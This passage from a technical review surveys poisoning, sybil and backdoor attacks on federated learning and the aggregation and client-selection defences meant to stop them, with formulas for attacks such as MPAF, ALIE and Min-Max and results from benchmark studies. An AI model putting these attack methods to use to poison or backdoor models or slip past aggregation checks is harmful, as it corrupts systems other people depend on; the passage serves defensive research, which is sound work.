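A uniform draw ignores everything clients report, but it can't protect a server that lets anyone join. If an attacker adds X fake clients to N genuine ones, its share of the draw is X/(N + X). For 1,000 genuine clients and a sample of ten, this gives:

| Fake clients | Share of all clients | Rounds with at least one | Rounds with at least five |
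|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | under 0.001% |
| 100 | 9% | 62% | 0.1% |
| 250 | 20% | 89% | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 62% |

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, designed an attack for fake clients with no training data. The attacker picks a model w′ with random parameters, which is no better than guessing, and every fake client sends

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = \lambda\,(w' - w_t) .$$

This pulls the global model towards the useless one. The factor λ was a million by default, though any value of at least 1 worked well in tests. Because w′ never changes, the pushes add up from round to round, and PoisonedFL later developed this idea. The attacker needs only the current global model, which the server sends to every client it selects. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) places MPAF at the simplest end of the range of attacks because it requires so little knowledge and ability.

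With 1,000 genuine clients, adding ten fake ones reduced a model trained with plain averaging to random guessing. A trimmed mean held up better, but 100 fake clients still lowered its accuracy on shopping records by 32%, and 250 lowered it by 49%. Two simpler attacks with 100 fake clients lowered it by at most 4%. The server in these tests knew how many fake updates it received each round and trimmed that many values from each end, but the attacker could still push the result towards the same end of the honest values every round.

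Adding a size limit didn't solve the problem. On pictures of clothes, accuracy under attack was at most 68% whatever the limit, compared with 85% without an attack.

Cao and Gong also varied the share of clients drawn per round from 1% to 100% and found little difference, partly because they ran more rounds when they drew fewer clients. Each client still took part about 200 times in training on pictures and 500 times in training on shopping records. At a 1% draw, that meant 20,000 and 50,000 rounds. The results show that sampling doesn't protect a server during long training, but they are weaker evidence about a short run in which most clients take part once or never.

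### Recognising sybils by their similarity

If one attacker directs many fake clients towards the same goal, their updates may resemble each other more than honest clients' updates do. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh based their FoolsGold defence on this idea in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*.

They first tested older rules for combining updates with ten honest clients, each holding a different handwritten digit. Up to nine sybils joined, each holding pictures of 1s labelled as 7s. Under plain averaging, the attack became much more successful as soon as the sybils outnumbered the one honest client that had 1s. Multi-Krum, which favours updates that resemble each other, did especially badly and discarded honest clients. The median and the trimmed mean also failed as the number of sybils grew.

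Sybils could also prevent training from ending. Servers often stop training when updates become small or the error no longer falls. Five sybils among 15 clients could delay that point indefinitely, and Multi-Krum set to tolerate two attackers didn't stop them.

FoolsGold adds up each client's updates over all rounds, since the noise in single updates can hide a common goal. Writing $V_i$ for the sum, it gives each client the weight

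$$a_i = 1 - \max_{j \ne i}\,\cos(V_i, V_j) .$$

If two sybils have a similarity of 0.98, FoolsGold gives each a weight of 0.02. An honest client whose highest similarity to any other client is 0.2 gets a weight of 0.8. If an honest client resembles a sybil, but the sybil resembles another client even more, FoolsGold reduces the honest client's penalty. It then rescales the weights so that the highest is 1.

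Small weights would still add up, because 990 sybils with a weight of 0.02 have as much influence as about 20 honest clients. FoolsGold's last step therefore stretches the weights. With the setting used in the experiments, weights below about 0.38 become 0 and those above about 0.62 become 1. FoolsGold stopped an attack by 990 sybils on ten honest clients, but failed when Fung and colleagues removed this step.

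Honest clients with similar data could look like sybils. Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold with different amounts of overlap between clients' data, and the attack succeeded on less than 1% of its targets in every case. But in a separate test on network traffic with one attacker, FoolsGold wrongly penalised an honest client.

FoolsGold is weakest against a single attacker, because no other attacker is sending similar updates. Adding Multi-Krum solved this in a test that combined five sybils with a model replacement attack. Sybils can also hide their similarity by adding opposite disturbances to their updates, which cancel out when the updates are summed. FoolsGold largely prevented this by comparing only the parameters that matter most to the model's output.

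Sybils can calculate how similar their updates are and send poisoned ones only when the similarity is low. Fung and colleagues acknowledge that this can defeat FoolsGold, although the attacker would have trouble finding the right threshold. A group that attacks a quarter of the time needs about four times as many sybils for the same influence. FoolsGold also conflicts with secure aggregation.

Every client sent updates in each round of these experiments, so they didn't test the defence under client sampling. If the server drew ten clients from the federation with 990 sybils, 90% of samples would contain no honest client. FoolsGold assumes that at least one client is honest, so its rescaling gives at least one client full weight. If it rescaled within a sample that had no honest client, it would give a sybil full weight. The server would also have to recognise returning clients to build up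 $V_i$, and sybils could erase their history by leaving and rejoining.

### Blocking honest clients

An attacker who controls part of the network can interfere without joining the federation. In *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) studied attackers who drop traffic from carefully chosen clients. In tests on three datasets, this significantly reduced the model's accuracy on a target population, even though the attackers saw only part of the network and couldn't read the encrypted messages. If only a few clients have data from that population, blocking them removes most of what the model could learn about it.

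Severi and colleagues found that a few malicious clients could worsen the damage from blocking by poisoning the model at the same time. Blocking other clients, like accidental dropouts, can also help poisoning by raising the attackers' share of the updates that arrive.

In their defence, the server identifies clients that are likely to improve accuracy on the target population and selects them more often. This reduced the damage, but a malicious client might try to win places by appearing useful to that population, much as ACE exploits contribution scores.

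*DROPFL*, a 2024 conference paper by Qian, Shen and colleagues, also presents attacks that make updates disappear after selection. The attacker controls the upload connections of some clients and can discard their updates every time, at random, or according to how valuable each client's data is. Random losses are harder to distinguish from ordinary connection failures. The third method estimates the value of a client's data from its updates, so the attacker must be able to read them.

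Lost updates did less damage than poisoned ones in most of the other experiments. In one test with uneven data, discarding the most valuable updates reduced accuracy from 47.8% to 44.5%. The effect grew as the data became more uneven. Training on handwritten digits also took more rounds to reach 90% accuracy.

### Which routes have researchers tested?

Only the fake clients in MPAF were tested as attackers against a working selection rule, the uniform draw. The evidence for the other routes is less direct:

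| Route | Evidence | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated loss | Oort favoured clients with accidental noise | that liars would win places and use them to poison |
| Inflated contribution score | ACE raised scores and ranks | that higher scores would win places |
| Many sybils | sybils defeated several aggregation rules with all clients taking part | how FoolsGold works with sampling |
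| Blocked traffic | lost updates reduced accuracy | how far blocking can give attackers a majority in a sample |

Researchers could test false loss reports directly and fairly easily by running Power-of-Choice or Oort with malicious clients that invent their losses, then measuring how many places those clients win and how much damage they do. Repeating the test with the same malicious clients but selecting clients uniformly at random would show how much of that damage comes from the false reports.

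## Which robust aggregation rules hold up in tests?

No robust aggregation rule stopped every attack in the large comparisons published since 2025. FLTrust did best against untargeted poisoning, provided the server had good data of its own, and Krum and its variants did well against simple backdoors. Both results depend heavily on the test, and a rule near the top in one paper can rank near the bottom in another.

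### Staying within the honest spread

A robust aggregation rule has to accept some variation because honest updates differ. Attacks designed to defeat these rules exploit this by keeping each malicious update about as close to the other updates as an honest one would be, but with all the malicious updates shifted in the same direction in every round.

Suppose the honest values for a parameter average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and ten of 50 clients are malicious and send −1. None of the malicious values looks unusual, since about 16% of honest values are lower. They shift the average of all 50 by −0.2 per round, which adds up to −20 after 100 rounds. Random variation among the honest clients adds up to only about 1.3 over the same period, because most of it cancels out. In practice, honest training would work against this drift, but a rule that only compares updates within a round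 can't detect it.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg built an attack on this idea in 2019, called *A Little Is Enough* or ALIE. The attackers estimate the average μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values for each parameter, and send a value z standard deviations from the average. They choose the largest z for which

$$\Phi(z) < \frac{K - \lfloor K/2 + 1 \rfloor}{K - X} ,$$

where X is the number of malicious clients in the sample and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. The formula leaves just enough honest values further out than the attackers' value to form a majority with the attackers. With 20 clients, a majority is 11, so four attackers need seven of the 16 honest values on their side, and z is only 0.16. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, they need just two of the 26 honest values, and z rises to 1.43. The median then lands exactly on the attackers' value. A plain average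 would move by only 0.68 standard deviations, less than half as far.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge") that the 2019 work showed such small shifts could get past Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan. ALIE assumes that clients have similar data and that their values follow a normal distribution.

In 2020, Fang, Cao and colleagues designed attacks for particular rules. Their attack on Krum first estimates whether honest training would raise or lower each parameter, and records this as a list of signs, s. It then pushes every parameter the other way, as far as Krum allows:

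$$\max \lambda \quad \text{such that Krum selects} \quad \Delta_{\text{mal}} = -\lambda s .$$

If no value of λ works, the attackers add more updates close to the malicious one, because Krum favours updates with close neighbours. Against the trimmed mean, attackers can use values at the edge of the honest range. In the earlier example with nine honest values from 0.06 to 0.14, a malicious 0.05 lowers the result from 0.10 to 0.095, just as −1.9 did, but is much harder to notice.

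Shejwalkar and Houmansadr showed in 2021 that attackers don't need to know the rule. Their Min-Max attack starts from the honest average and moves in a harmful direction p, for example directly against that average:

$$\max \gamma \quad \text{such that} \quad \max_i \lVert \Delta_{\text{mal}} - \Delta_i \rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert , \qquad \Delta_{\text{mal}} = \bar\Delta + \gamma p .$$

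Here i and j run over the honest clients, so the malicious update is never further from an honest one than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. A variant called Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances instead. Uneven data spreads out the honest updates, which lets the attacker move further from their average. For a single parameter with honest values from 0.06 to 0.14, a Min-Max attacker can submit a value as low as 0.06. If the honest values run from −0.3 to 0.5, the attacker can go down to −0.3, which is ten times as far from the average.

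### Fifteen attacks against seventeen defences

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested all three kinds of attack in the broadest comparison so far, running 15 attacks against 17 defences. They trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with even and uneven data, and with one or several passes of local training per round. Every client took part in every round, and apparently 24 of 50 clients were malicious on MNIST and 4 of 20 on CIFAR-10.

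On average across all the defences, ALIE lowered accuracy on MNIST from 95% to 58%, Min-Max to 60% and Fang and colleagues' attack to 61%. On CIFAR-10, the same attacks lowered it from 71% to 70%, 66% and 51%, respectively. ALIE was almost harmless on CIFAR-10 because its formula gives a small z when only four of 20 clients are malicious. Much cruder attacks that send random noise or reverse the sign of an honest update did about as well overall, because many of the defences don't reliably filter even those.

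The next table shows averages over eight untargeted attacks and seven targeted ones, six of which are backdoors. DnC, a defence that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed along with their attacks, finds the direction in which the updates differ most and discards the updates furthest along it.

| Rule | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
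|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62% | 57% | 77% | 58% |
| Size limit | 78% | 65% | 76% | 55% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 73% | 69% | 42% | 55% |
| Trimmed mean | 59% | 62% | 69% | 62% |
| Geometric median | 60% | 67% | 63% | 52% |
| Krum | 58% | 60% | 29% | 9% |
| Multi-Krum | 57% | 65% | 33% | 9% |
| Bulyan | 56% | 63% | 28% | 11% |
| FLTrust | 92% | 72% | 19% | 46% |
| DnC | 83% | 70% | 53% | 18% |
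| FLAME | 77% | 67% | 22% | 18% |

On MNIST, untargeted attacks did more damage under Krum, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan than under a plain average. But 24 of the 50 clients were malicious, and Krum tolerates at most 23, Multi-Krum fewer, and Bulyan only 11. The trimmed mean tolerates 24 but then averages just two values per parameter. On CIFAR-10, four of the 20 clients were malicious, which is within the limits of Krum and Bulyan, and all four rules beat the plain average.

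A separate test on MNIST used five, ten and 24 attackers among the 50 clients. Average accuracy under untargeted attacks fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but by only about 1% with FLTrust and DnC. The median and Bulyan had a near-perfect record against untargeted attacks in the AirTrojan experiments, but those tests used evenly divided data and far fewer attackers.

The ranking changes for targeted attacks. Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan did best on CIFAR-10, while the median hardly improved on the plain average. Krum discards a suspicious update entirely, whereas the median may still use some of that update's values. FLTrust also did poorly on CIFAR-10, perhaps because a backdoor update can point in much the same direction as an honest one. In these tests, the server's trusted data had the same distribution as the clients' data, which is the best case for FLTrust.

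Bucketing, which averages small groups of updates before applying Krum, did worst of all the rules. If 24 of 50 clients are malicious, about 73% of random pairs include at least one attacker, so most of the averages Krum receives include a malicious update.

Running time also varied widely. Krum, the median and similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long as a plain average, and DnC took 735 times as long. DeepSight, which inspects each client's model in detail, took 1.7 million times as long, even though the network was tiny.

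### Backdoors when clients are drawn at random

In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors under more realistic conditions. The server drew 10 of 100 clients per round for CIFAR-10, and 30 of 3,550 for FEMNIST. One client in ten was malicious, so about a third of the CIFAR-10 rounds included no attacker. The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds. The attackers didn't know which aggregation rule the server used.

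With a fixed pattern of pixels as the trigger, the backdoor's average success rate over the last 30 rounds was 58% on CIFAR-10 and 65% on FEMNIST under plain averaging. Krum reduced these rates to 5% and less than 1%. The trimmed mean raised them to 83% and 86%, and the geometric median raised them to 81% and 99%.

Surprisingly, these two rules did worse than no defence. Dao and colleagues say the poisoned updates are too similar to honest ones for the rules to remove, but this doesn't explain why the backdoor became stronger. The server's step size may have contributed. Dao and colleagues found that smaller steps slow a backdoor down but make it last longer. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor stayed above 50% for 263 rounds after the attack under plain averaging, compared with 20 under the trimmed mean. If plain averaging used smaller steps, the comparison was unfair to the trimmed mean.

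Backdoors on rare inputs were harder to stop. With Krum, they still had a success rate of 33% on CIFAR-10 and 97% on FEMNIST. The server gave Multi-Krum the exact number of malicious updates in each round, but on FEMNIST, only 2% of the updates it removed in this attack were malicious. If it had removed updates at random, about 10% would have been malicious, so the attackers' updates looked more typical than those of honest clients.

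Two other attacks optimise the trigger to exploit the current model. One of them, IBA, reached a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 against every robust rule but one. However, its trigger already worked on up to 60% of the test images before any client had sent a poisoned update. Aggregation rules can't remove a weakness that the model acquired from honest training, so these results are weak evidence of how well the rules filter updates.

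The exception was robust learning rate (RLR), a 2021 rule that reverses the server's step for any parameter when too few clients agree on its direction. It held the fixed trigger's success rate to 11% on CIFAR-10 and less than 1% on FEMNIST. But in training from the start without any attack, RLR reached only 28% accuracy, compared with 75% for plain averaging. FoolsGold reached 10% and the median 54%, while a size limit lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points.

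Dao and colleagues also tested scaled updates sent in a single round, as in model replacement. A size limit and the trimmed mean each stopped these attacks almost completely on both datasets. With Krum, the backdoor succeeded 76% of the time on CIFAR-10, because several scaled updates resembled each other. The size limit did little against attackers who behaved less conspicuously over many rounds, and the fixed trigger succeeded 49% and 67% of the time.

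### Attackers who don't communicate

ALIE, Min-Max and similar attacks normally require malicious clients to share information. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) argues that this is unrealistic for phones, because an attacker with 20% of a million clients would have to coordinate 200,000 devices, and firewalls might detect the traffic.

In this attack, each malicious client works alone. It computes an honest update from its device's data and then shifts it in the opposite direction. It decides how far to shift the update by using the global model's changes over past rounds to estimate how much honest updates vary. The attackers' updates still reinforce each other, because honest updates point in roughly the same direction on most devices and every attacker shifts its update the other way.

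Mouri and colleagues assumed that 20% of clients were malicious. On MNIST, with all clients taking part, the attack lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points under plain averaging, 15 under the trimmed mean, 13 under Multi-Krum and 12 under the median. Accuracy fell by only seven points under FLTrust, but by 79 under FLAME and 81 under SignGuard, two newer defences. SignGuard groups updates by their signs.

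Mouri and colleagues say that their attack outperforms all earlier ones in almost all cases. One exception is Fang and colleagues' attack, under which the median lost 14 points and the trimmed mean 21 on the same task. That attack had access to all the attackers' updates and to the server's aggregation rule, which evidently still helped.

The pattern was similar when the task was recognising handwritten characters from EMNIST and the server drew 500 of 50,000 clients per round. Accuracy fell by 14 percentage points under the median, 16 under Multi-Krum, 21 under the trimmed mean, 68 under FLAME and 2 under FLTrust. Sampling made little difference because the samples were large. About 95% would contain between 82 and 118 attackers, which keeps the malicious share close to 20%.

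In a real federation of this kind, though, the attack would have the same problem as PoisonedFL, because only selected clients receive the global model. A client with a 1% chance of selection would receive two consecutive models about once in 10,000 rounds. It could still compare models from rounds further apart, but would then have to guess how much of the difference came from a single round.

They recommend FLTrust if the server can obtain trusted data, and otherwise Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. FLTrust's accuracy on shopping records fell from 74% to 62% when they skewed the trusted data's mix of classes further. Like Dao and colleagues, they also object that keeping data on the server conflicts with the purpose of federated learning. The objection is good if the data comes from clients, but not if the operator collects it separately, for instance from paid volunteers.

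### Updates shaped so that Krum keeps them

Krum did well in BackFed against attackers who weren't trying to defeat it. *Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) tested attackers who knew the server used Krum or Multi-Krum but couldn't see honest clients' updates. The attackers trained several clean models on their own data to estimate what honest updates look like. They then adjusted a backdoor update until it lay in the densest part of the clean models' updates, where Krum is most likely to select it.

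The server drew ten of 100 clients per round, three of them malicious, and the aggregation rule was given the number of malicious clients. On CIFAR-10, the attack by Subramanian and colleagues reached a final backdoor success rate of 100% under Krum and 99.7% under Multi-Krum, while ordinary accuracy stayed above 91%. Scaling up a backdoor update achieved 8% and 5% under the same two rules. Their attack also reached 98% under the trimmed mean, although they hadn't designed it for that rule.

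Krum selected a malicious update in 29 of 100 rounds, about as often as random selection would with three attackers among ten clients. The attack therefore made malicious updates indistinguishable from honest ones under Krum, which was enough for the backdoor to succeed.

Three attackers in every round is a strong assumption. If 10% of clients were malicious and the server sampled clients uniformly, only 6% of rounds would include three or more attackers. But the attack also reached 98% under Krum with one attacker per round, the average for that share. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the attack depends on how well the attackers' data represents other clients' data, and that malicious updates would be harder to disguise if honest updates were very similar.

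### Attackers who change their behaviour

Many rules are designed for a fixed number of malicious updates, but attackers can behave honestly in some rounds and attack in others. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a clustering defence for this situation. Clustering defences that always keep the larger of two groups discard honest updates when nobody attacks, and keep malicious ones when attackers are the majority.

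EnCAgg avoids this by relying on at least two clients the server knows are honest. The server reduces each update to two numbers, its positions along the two directions in which the updates vary most. It then groups points that are close together, using the distance between two known honest clients to decide what counts as close, and picks the group that contains or lies nearest to those clients. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of this group so that honest clients with slightly unusual data can still join it. The server averages only the real updates in the final group.

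Zhang, Yang and colleagues report that EnCAgg outperformed earlier defences on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a news recommendation dataset, with both low and high shares of attackers. The method relies on known honest clients, so it is more suitable for a group of hospitals than for phones, where the server would have to verify some devices and make sure they took part in every round.

Reducing each update to two numbers could also hide an attack. If many parameters each change slightly, the difference may barely appear in the two directions the server examines. The proof limits how far a malicious update can differ from an honest one, but the limit grows with the number of parameters, so it gives little assurance for large models.

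### The results by rule

The next table shows the clearest results. "All" means that every client took part in each round, and "sampled" means that the server picked some of them. Percentages are backdoor success rates unless stated otherwise. Losses under XFED are for MNIST and EMNIST unless the table names another dataset. Most figures in the last column show how many percentage points of accuracy a rule lost compared with plain averaging in Dao and colleagues' runs without attackers.

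| Rule | Withstood | Defeated by | Accuracy lost without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit | scaled update in one round, under 1% (sampled) | repeated fixed trigger, 49–67% (sampled) | 1.5 |
| Median | XFED, 12–14 points lost (all and sampled) | fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, 60% (sampled) | 20.7 |
| Trimmed mean | scaled update in one round, under 1% (sampled) | repeated fixed trigger, 83–86% (sampled) | 4.0 |
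| Geometric median | scaled update on FEMNIST, under 1% (sampled) | repeated fixed trigger, 81–99% (sampled) | 5.9 |
| Krum | fixed trigger, at most 5% (sampled) | updates shaped for Krum, 100% (sampled, three attackers per round) | 6.6 |
| Multi-Krum | fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, 12% (sampled); XFED, 13–16 points lost (all and sampled) | updates shaped for Krum, 99.7% (sampled, three attackers per round) | 2.3, with F known to be zero |
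| Bulyan | targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, 11% (all) | untargeted attacks with 24 of 50 malicious (all) | no figure |
| FLTrust | XFED, 2–7 points lost (all and sampled), 9 on CIFAR-10 (all) | targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, 46% (all) | under 1 on MNIST and EMNIST, about 6 on CIFAR-10, in the XFED tests |
| DnC | untargeted attacks, about 1% lower accuracy with 24 of 50 malicious than with five (all) | targeted attacks on MNIST, 53% (all) | no figure |
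| FLAME | targeted attacks, 18–22% (all) | XFED, 68–79 points lost (all and sampled); fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, 84% (sampled) | 2.2 |
| FoolsGold | XFED on EMNIST, 10 points lost (sampled) | fixed trigger, 87–98% (sampled) | 64.6 |
| RLR | fixed trigger, at most 11% (sampled) | IBA's optimised triggers, 61–74% (sampled) | 46.9 |

### Why the rankings differ

Uneven data explains many of the differences. In the SoK tests on MNIST with one local training step per round, average accuracy under the Min-Max attack was 87% when clients had similar data and 28% when they didn't. Without an attack, uneven data lowered accuracy by only three points. With uneven data, a rule can also reduce accuracy substantially when nobody attacks. On evenly divided data in the XFED tests, using the median lowered accuracy by less than half a point on MNIST and about four points on CIFAR-10. In BackFed, where clients'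 data differed, it lowered accuracy by 21 points.

Some rules also received information that a real operator wouldn't have. BackFed set Multi-Krum's F to the actual number of malicious updates in each round, so the rule removed nothing in rounds without attackers and never raised a false alarm. An operator who set F = 3 for every round would discard three honest updates when no attackers were sampled and keep some malicious ones when more than three were.

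The way attackers are selected also affects test results. The distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which divides its trigger among attackers, did well in its original tests, where attackers took part at the same time. When Dao and colleagues selected clients at random and kept the trigger the same size, DBA succeeded on 38% of inputs on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on FEMNIST under plain averaging, compared with 58% and 65% for an undivided trigger. DBA became more effective again when they restored conditions similar to the original ones. A defence tested only against DBA with random selection would therefore look better than it is.

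Programming errors affect the rankings too. Dao and colleagues found that the published code for most attacks added the trigger after preparing the image for the model, although a real attacker would have to alter the original image. In the code for A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger, pixel values could go outside the possible range, and the attack became much weaker once Dao and colleagues corrected this. Implementation or settings may also partly explain why FoolsGold's results vary so much. Without an attack, it reached 95% accuracy on MNIST in the XFED tests, within half a point of plain averaging, but 10% in BackFed.

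How well a rule holds up may depend most on whether the attackers know the server uses it. BackFed and *Bypassing Krum* both used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, sampled ten at a time. Krum held a fixed trigger's success rate to 5% when the attackers ignored the rule, but the rate reached 98% with one attacker per round who had prepared for it. The models and other settings also differed, so the attackers' knowledge doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, operators should expect a rule that did well against unprepared attackers to do worse once attackers learn that the server uses it.

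## Can the selection step itself be protected?

Operators can partly protect the selection step. A server can select clients less often if they have sent bad updates before, and it can let clients check that it drew the sample at random. Neither measure removes malicious clients altogether. To limit the harm from those that remain, a server can train many models on small groups of clients and combine the models' predictions by vote.

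### Selecting clients by their record

A server that selects clients at random may keep inviting a client whose updates it has repeatedly rejected. Wan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Shielding Federated Learning*, used 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, to illustrate how this can reduce accuracy. The server drew ten clients per round and discarded every malicious update, which left updates from only seven honest clients on average. The final model was about 5% less accurate than one trained on ten honest clients per round.

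Their remedy, MAB-RFL, treats selection as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while playing them. For each client i, the server counts the updates it has accepted, $a_i$, and those it has rejected, $r_i$, starting both counts at 1. In each round, it draws a probability

$$p_i \sim \text{Beta}(a_i, r_i)$$

and selects the client with that probability. The Beta distribution covers values from 0 to 1 and has an average of $a_i/(a_i + r_i)$. A new client therefore has a 50% chance of selection. After 18 accepted updates and no rejections, its chance is 95%, and after 18 rejections and no accepted updates, it is 5%.

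The server draws a new $p_i$ every round and uses it only once, so a client's overall chance is exactly $a_i/(a_i + r_i)$ however much $p_i$ varies. Clients with short records therefore get no extra chance from their more variable draws, contrary to the paper's claim. The variation does matter in the original bandit method, where the player always picks the machine with the highest draw.

The server filters updates in two steps. To catch sybils, it first links updates that point in very similar directions and rejects the largest linked group. It then combines each remaining update with the client's earlier ones, reduces the results to their main features and sorts them into two clusters. If the clusters point in sufficiently different directions, it rejects the smaller one.

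In tests with 50 clients on CIFAR-10, MAB-RFL held up well even when 48% of clients were malicious:

| Attack | Krum | Median | DnC | MAB-RFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 75% | 75% | 76% |
| Label flipping | 27% | 46% | 67% | 74% |
| ALIE | 10% | 10% | 41% | 74% |
| Optimised attack | 10% | 10% | 60% | 68% |

In the optimised attack, half of the malicious clients sent a harmful update and the other half copied an honest client's update, so that the sybil check would reject the copied updates instead of the harmful ones. The paper's claim that the attacks had no impact on MAB-RFL on CIFAR-10 is too strong, because this attack lowered its accuracy by eight percentage points.

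### Clients that behave well first

Wan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, identified a weakness in MAB-RFL. Malicious clients can send good updates early on, build up a good record and then attack. Their defence therefore keeps two records for each client, one for the whole of training and one for the last ten rounds in which the server selected it. It uses the worse of the two, adding 1 to each count. The difference is large for a client that changes its behaviour:

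| Client's record | Chance under MAB-RFL | Chance under the four-pronged defence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 accepted | 99% | 92% |
| 90 accepted, then 10 rejected | 89% | 8% |
| 90 rejected, then 10 accepted | 11% | 11% |
| Every tenth update rejected, 100 in total | 89% | 83% |

The last row shows that an attacker could get around the new rule by attacking only once in every ten selections. It would keep most of its places even if the server caught every attack. Wan and colleagues changed the rule because of attackers who behave well at first, but they didn't test any. The malicious clients in their experiments used the same attacks throughout.

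Selection is the first of the defence's four parts. The server also rejects updates that point in almost the same direction as each other, removes outliers, and uses a small neural network to correct updates that look slightly distorted. With 15 of 50 clients malicious, the full defence reached 73 to 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under four attacks, compared with about 76% for plain averaging without an attack. Removing the selection step lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.4 points, while removing the outlier detector lowered it by as much as 10.5 points, so the defence relied more on filtering than on selection.

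### Limits of selection by record

If a malicious update passes the filter, the server records it in the client's favour and becomes more likely to select that client again. The backdoor updates that Subramanian and colleagues shaped to look typical would probably have this effect, at least against filters that look for outliers.

MAB-RFL can also penalise honest clients with unusual data twice, because a client whose updates are often rejected is then selected less often. Suppose the filter accepts 20% of such a client's updates. Its chance of selection settles at about 20%, so its data reaches the model in about 4% of rounds (20% of 20%). If the server instead selected every client half the time, the client would contribute in 10% of rounds. In a test with very uneven data, the four-pronged defence reached 53.6% accuracy under ALIE, compared with 54.4% without an attack. However, average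 accuracy can stay high even when a few clients with rare data are excluded.

Neither rule suits large federations of phones. If a server selects 1,000 of a million phones in each of 1,000 rounds, each phone is selected once on average. Under MAB-RFL, one accepted update raises a phone's chance of selection from 1/2 to 2/3, and one rejection lowers it to 1/3. Even with a perfect filter, an honest phone is therefore only twice as likely as a malicious one to be selected again after one observation. Both rules would also need rescaling. As published, MAB-RFL would select about half a million phones in the first round, and the four-pronged defence has all clients take part in the first ten rounds, which would include every attacker.

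An attacker with a bad record can also register again. Under MAB-RFL, this would raise its chance of being selected from 5% back to 50%. Selection by record therefore works best in a federation of perhaps a few dozen known clients whose individual updates the server can inspect.

### Asking clients to judge the model

*Robust federated learning client selection with combinatorial class representations and data augmentation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Grace, a framework meant to select useful clients while excluding backdoor attackers. Each client first cleans its local model to make it more resistant to backdoors, then summarises how the model represents each class of data. The server chooses clients by how their summaries combine. The paper reports defence performance more than 50% better than leading backdoor defences, and accuracy up to 3.19% better than leading selection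 methods.

Since clients produce the summaries, an attacker might send one from a clean model and then submit a poisoned update. Grace would need a way to check that the summary matches the update.

Assumpcao and Villas (2025), in *Fast, Private, and Protected*, avoid inspecting individual updates, so their method, FPP, also works under secure aggregation. They first presented it at a conference in 2024. At the start of a round, the server draws a group of candidates, favouring those with a good reputation. Each candidate reports the current global model's loss on its own data. If the average reported loss, $e_t$, satisfies

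$$e_t > 1.25\,e^* ,$$

where $e^*$ is the average for the last approved model, the server discards the current model and restores the approved one. It also multiplies the reputation of every client that trained in the bad round by 0.85. After a good round, it multiplies their reputations by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1. The candidates with the highest losses then train, as in Power-of-Choice.

Assumpcao and Villas tested FPP on artificial data with 12 clients, one of them malicious. The server chose nine candidates and trained with six. When the attacker sent random noise or reversed its update, FPP reached about 80% accuracy, similar to a trimmed mean, while plain averaging failed. The attacker's reputation fell to about 0.05, while honest clients' reputations stayed at 0.85 or above.

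FPP relies on honest loss reports, and the experiments didn't include false ones. Suppose the last approved loss was 0.5 and the model hasn't changed much, so eight honest candidates report 0.5 again. A single malicious candidate can report 1.7, which raises the average to 0.63, just above the limit of 0.625. The server then throws away a good round and lowers the reputation of the clients that trained in it. With equal reputations, the attacker would be among the nine candidates in 75% of rounds. After each rollback, the server restarts the selection, and the attacker can then report a low loss to avoid being chosen for training, so it never loses reputation itself.

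Attackers can also use false reports to protect a damaged model. If the true loss rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the server should restore the old model. But if two of the nine candidates report a loss of zero, the average is only 0.62 and the server accepts the damaged model. Using the median of the reported losses would resist a few false reports of either kind, and the server could compute it because FPP doesn't hide the individual losses.

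Patient attackers don't need to lie. A client that alternates between attacking and training honestly keeps its reputation between 0.85 and 1, because one good round makes up for one bad round. Raising the loss by 20% per round also stays within the limit, and after five rounds the loss would be about 2.5 times as high. A backdoor might not raise the reported loss at all, but Assumpcao and Villas leave backdoors to future work.

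### When the server manipulates the sample

Selecting clients by their record assumes an honest server, but clients may have reason to distrust the server too. In the biased selection attack, a dishonest server manipulates which clients are sampled in order to learn a particular client's update. The server does this to breach that client's privacy, not to steer the global model, which it could change directly.

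*Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Thai and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions of the attack, both of which get around secure aggregation. In the first, the server selects the victim together with clients that it controls, which can be sybils it created. Suppose nine colluding clients each send +0.1 for a parameter and the secure sum is +1.2. The server subtracts 0.9 and learns that the victim sent +0.3.

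In the second version, the server acts alone. It selects the victim with a group of honest clients, then selects the same group without the victim in the next round. If it sends out the same global model both times, the honest clients' results hardly change, so the difference between the two sums is approximately the victim's contribution.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the second version on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, selecting six per round. They used the approximate model to try to determine whether particular pictures were in the victim's training data. They were right 74% of the time on average and 92% for one class of pictures, compared with 50% for guessing.

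### Letting clients check the draw

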